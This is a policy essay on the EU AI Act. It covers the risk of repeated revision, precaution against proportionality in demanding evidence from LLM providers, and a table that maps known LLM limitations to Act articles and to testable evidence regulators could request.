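Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, warns that lawmakers can make a technology harder to control by constantly revising the rules. The EU adopted a directive on electronic money in 2000, but new services such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, and a new directive followed in 2009. The EU's 2008 aviation rules left drones to a fragmented system of national authorities, so the EU had to intervene again in 2018. Pagallo thinks the AI Act risks needing similar revisions because it abandoned its original aim of technological neutrality, or applying the same rules whatever the technology. The first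 draft was meant to provide a single, future-proof definition of AI. The final text has five AI-related definitions and a threshold for powerful models based on the computation used in training.

The EU amended the Act before its main high-risk rules applied. This supports Pagallo's warning, though late standards were one reason for the amendment, alongside fast-moving technology. Too many amendments also deprive companies of the certainty they need to invest in tests. He admits that revision may be inevitable. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, and more general reports are due from August 2028.

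His argument also applies to numerical limits. A maximum hallucination rate written into the Act would soon be too strict for one use and too lax for another. The Act can state the lasting duty, such as measuring errors on the product's own task, and leave the figures to standards that experts can revise. The drawback is less democratic control over figures that determine how many people a system may wrongly reject.

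Others draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of evidence and ask for more. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's advance controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. Precaution supports asking a provider for evidence before anyone has proved harm. The provider can run tests that a rejected applicant cannot, and if missing evidence counted in the provider's favour, it would gain by not testing. Uuk reports a related political demand from November, when civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

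Demanding more evidence makes sense only if someone can produce it. A provider can measure how often its tool changes a decision when given the same CV twice, but it cannot fully explain the calculations behind a score. A regulator that insisted on a full explanation would probably receive a long document of little value. The demand must also be proportionate, since requiring a test whose burden outweighs the harm it could prevent would deprive people of useful tools. Prohibiting a use may still be justified where adequate evidence is impossible and a mistake would be grave.

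What the regulator demands should also cover the conditions in which people will use the system. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that an AI agent's consistent behaviour does not predict how it will act in new conditions. Two years without complaints about a tool that screens the CVs of applicants for shop assistant jobs would therefore be poor evidence that it can assess nurses.

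There is no prospect of a reform that satisfies everyone. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think that it goes too far. Both sides could still accept requests that a provider can meet with existing methods:

| Documented limit | Main requirement | Evidence that a regulator could reasonably demand |
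|---|---|---|
| The same case gets different answers | Articles 12 and 15 | The share of decisions that change in repeated runs, and logs of the settings and model version |
| Harmless changes in wording or layout alter the result | Article 15 | The number of changed decisions for each type of edit, on cases like those of real users |
| The model presents false statements as fact | Articles 13 and 15 | Error and abstention rates on the product's own task, counted by answer as well as by statement |
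| The system treats groups differently | Articles 10 and 11 | Counterfactual tests and error rates by group, with sample sizes and a tolerance fixed in advance |
| Stated reasons may omit the real cause | Articles 13 and 86 | Tests of which facts change the decision, and a warning to users about the model's own explanations |
| People miss the system's errors | Article 14 | The shares of wrong outputs that users correct and of right outputs that they reverse, under realistic conditions |
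| Performance changes after an update | Articles 9, 43 and 72 | Results before and after the update, compared with the assessed version and with limits set in advance |
| People use the system for unplanned tasks | Articles 9 and 72 | A regular review of actual uses, and the provider's response to new ones |
| The provider cannot inspect the underlying LLM | Articles 25 and 53 | The supplier's documentation and written agreement, a list of what it withheld, and the provider's own tests |
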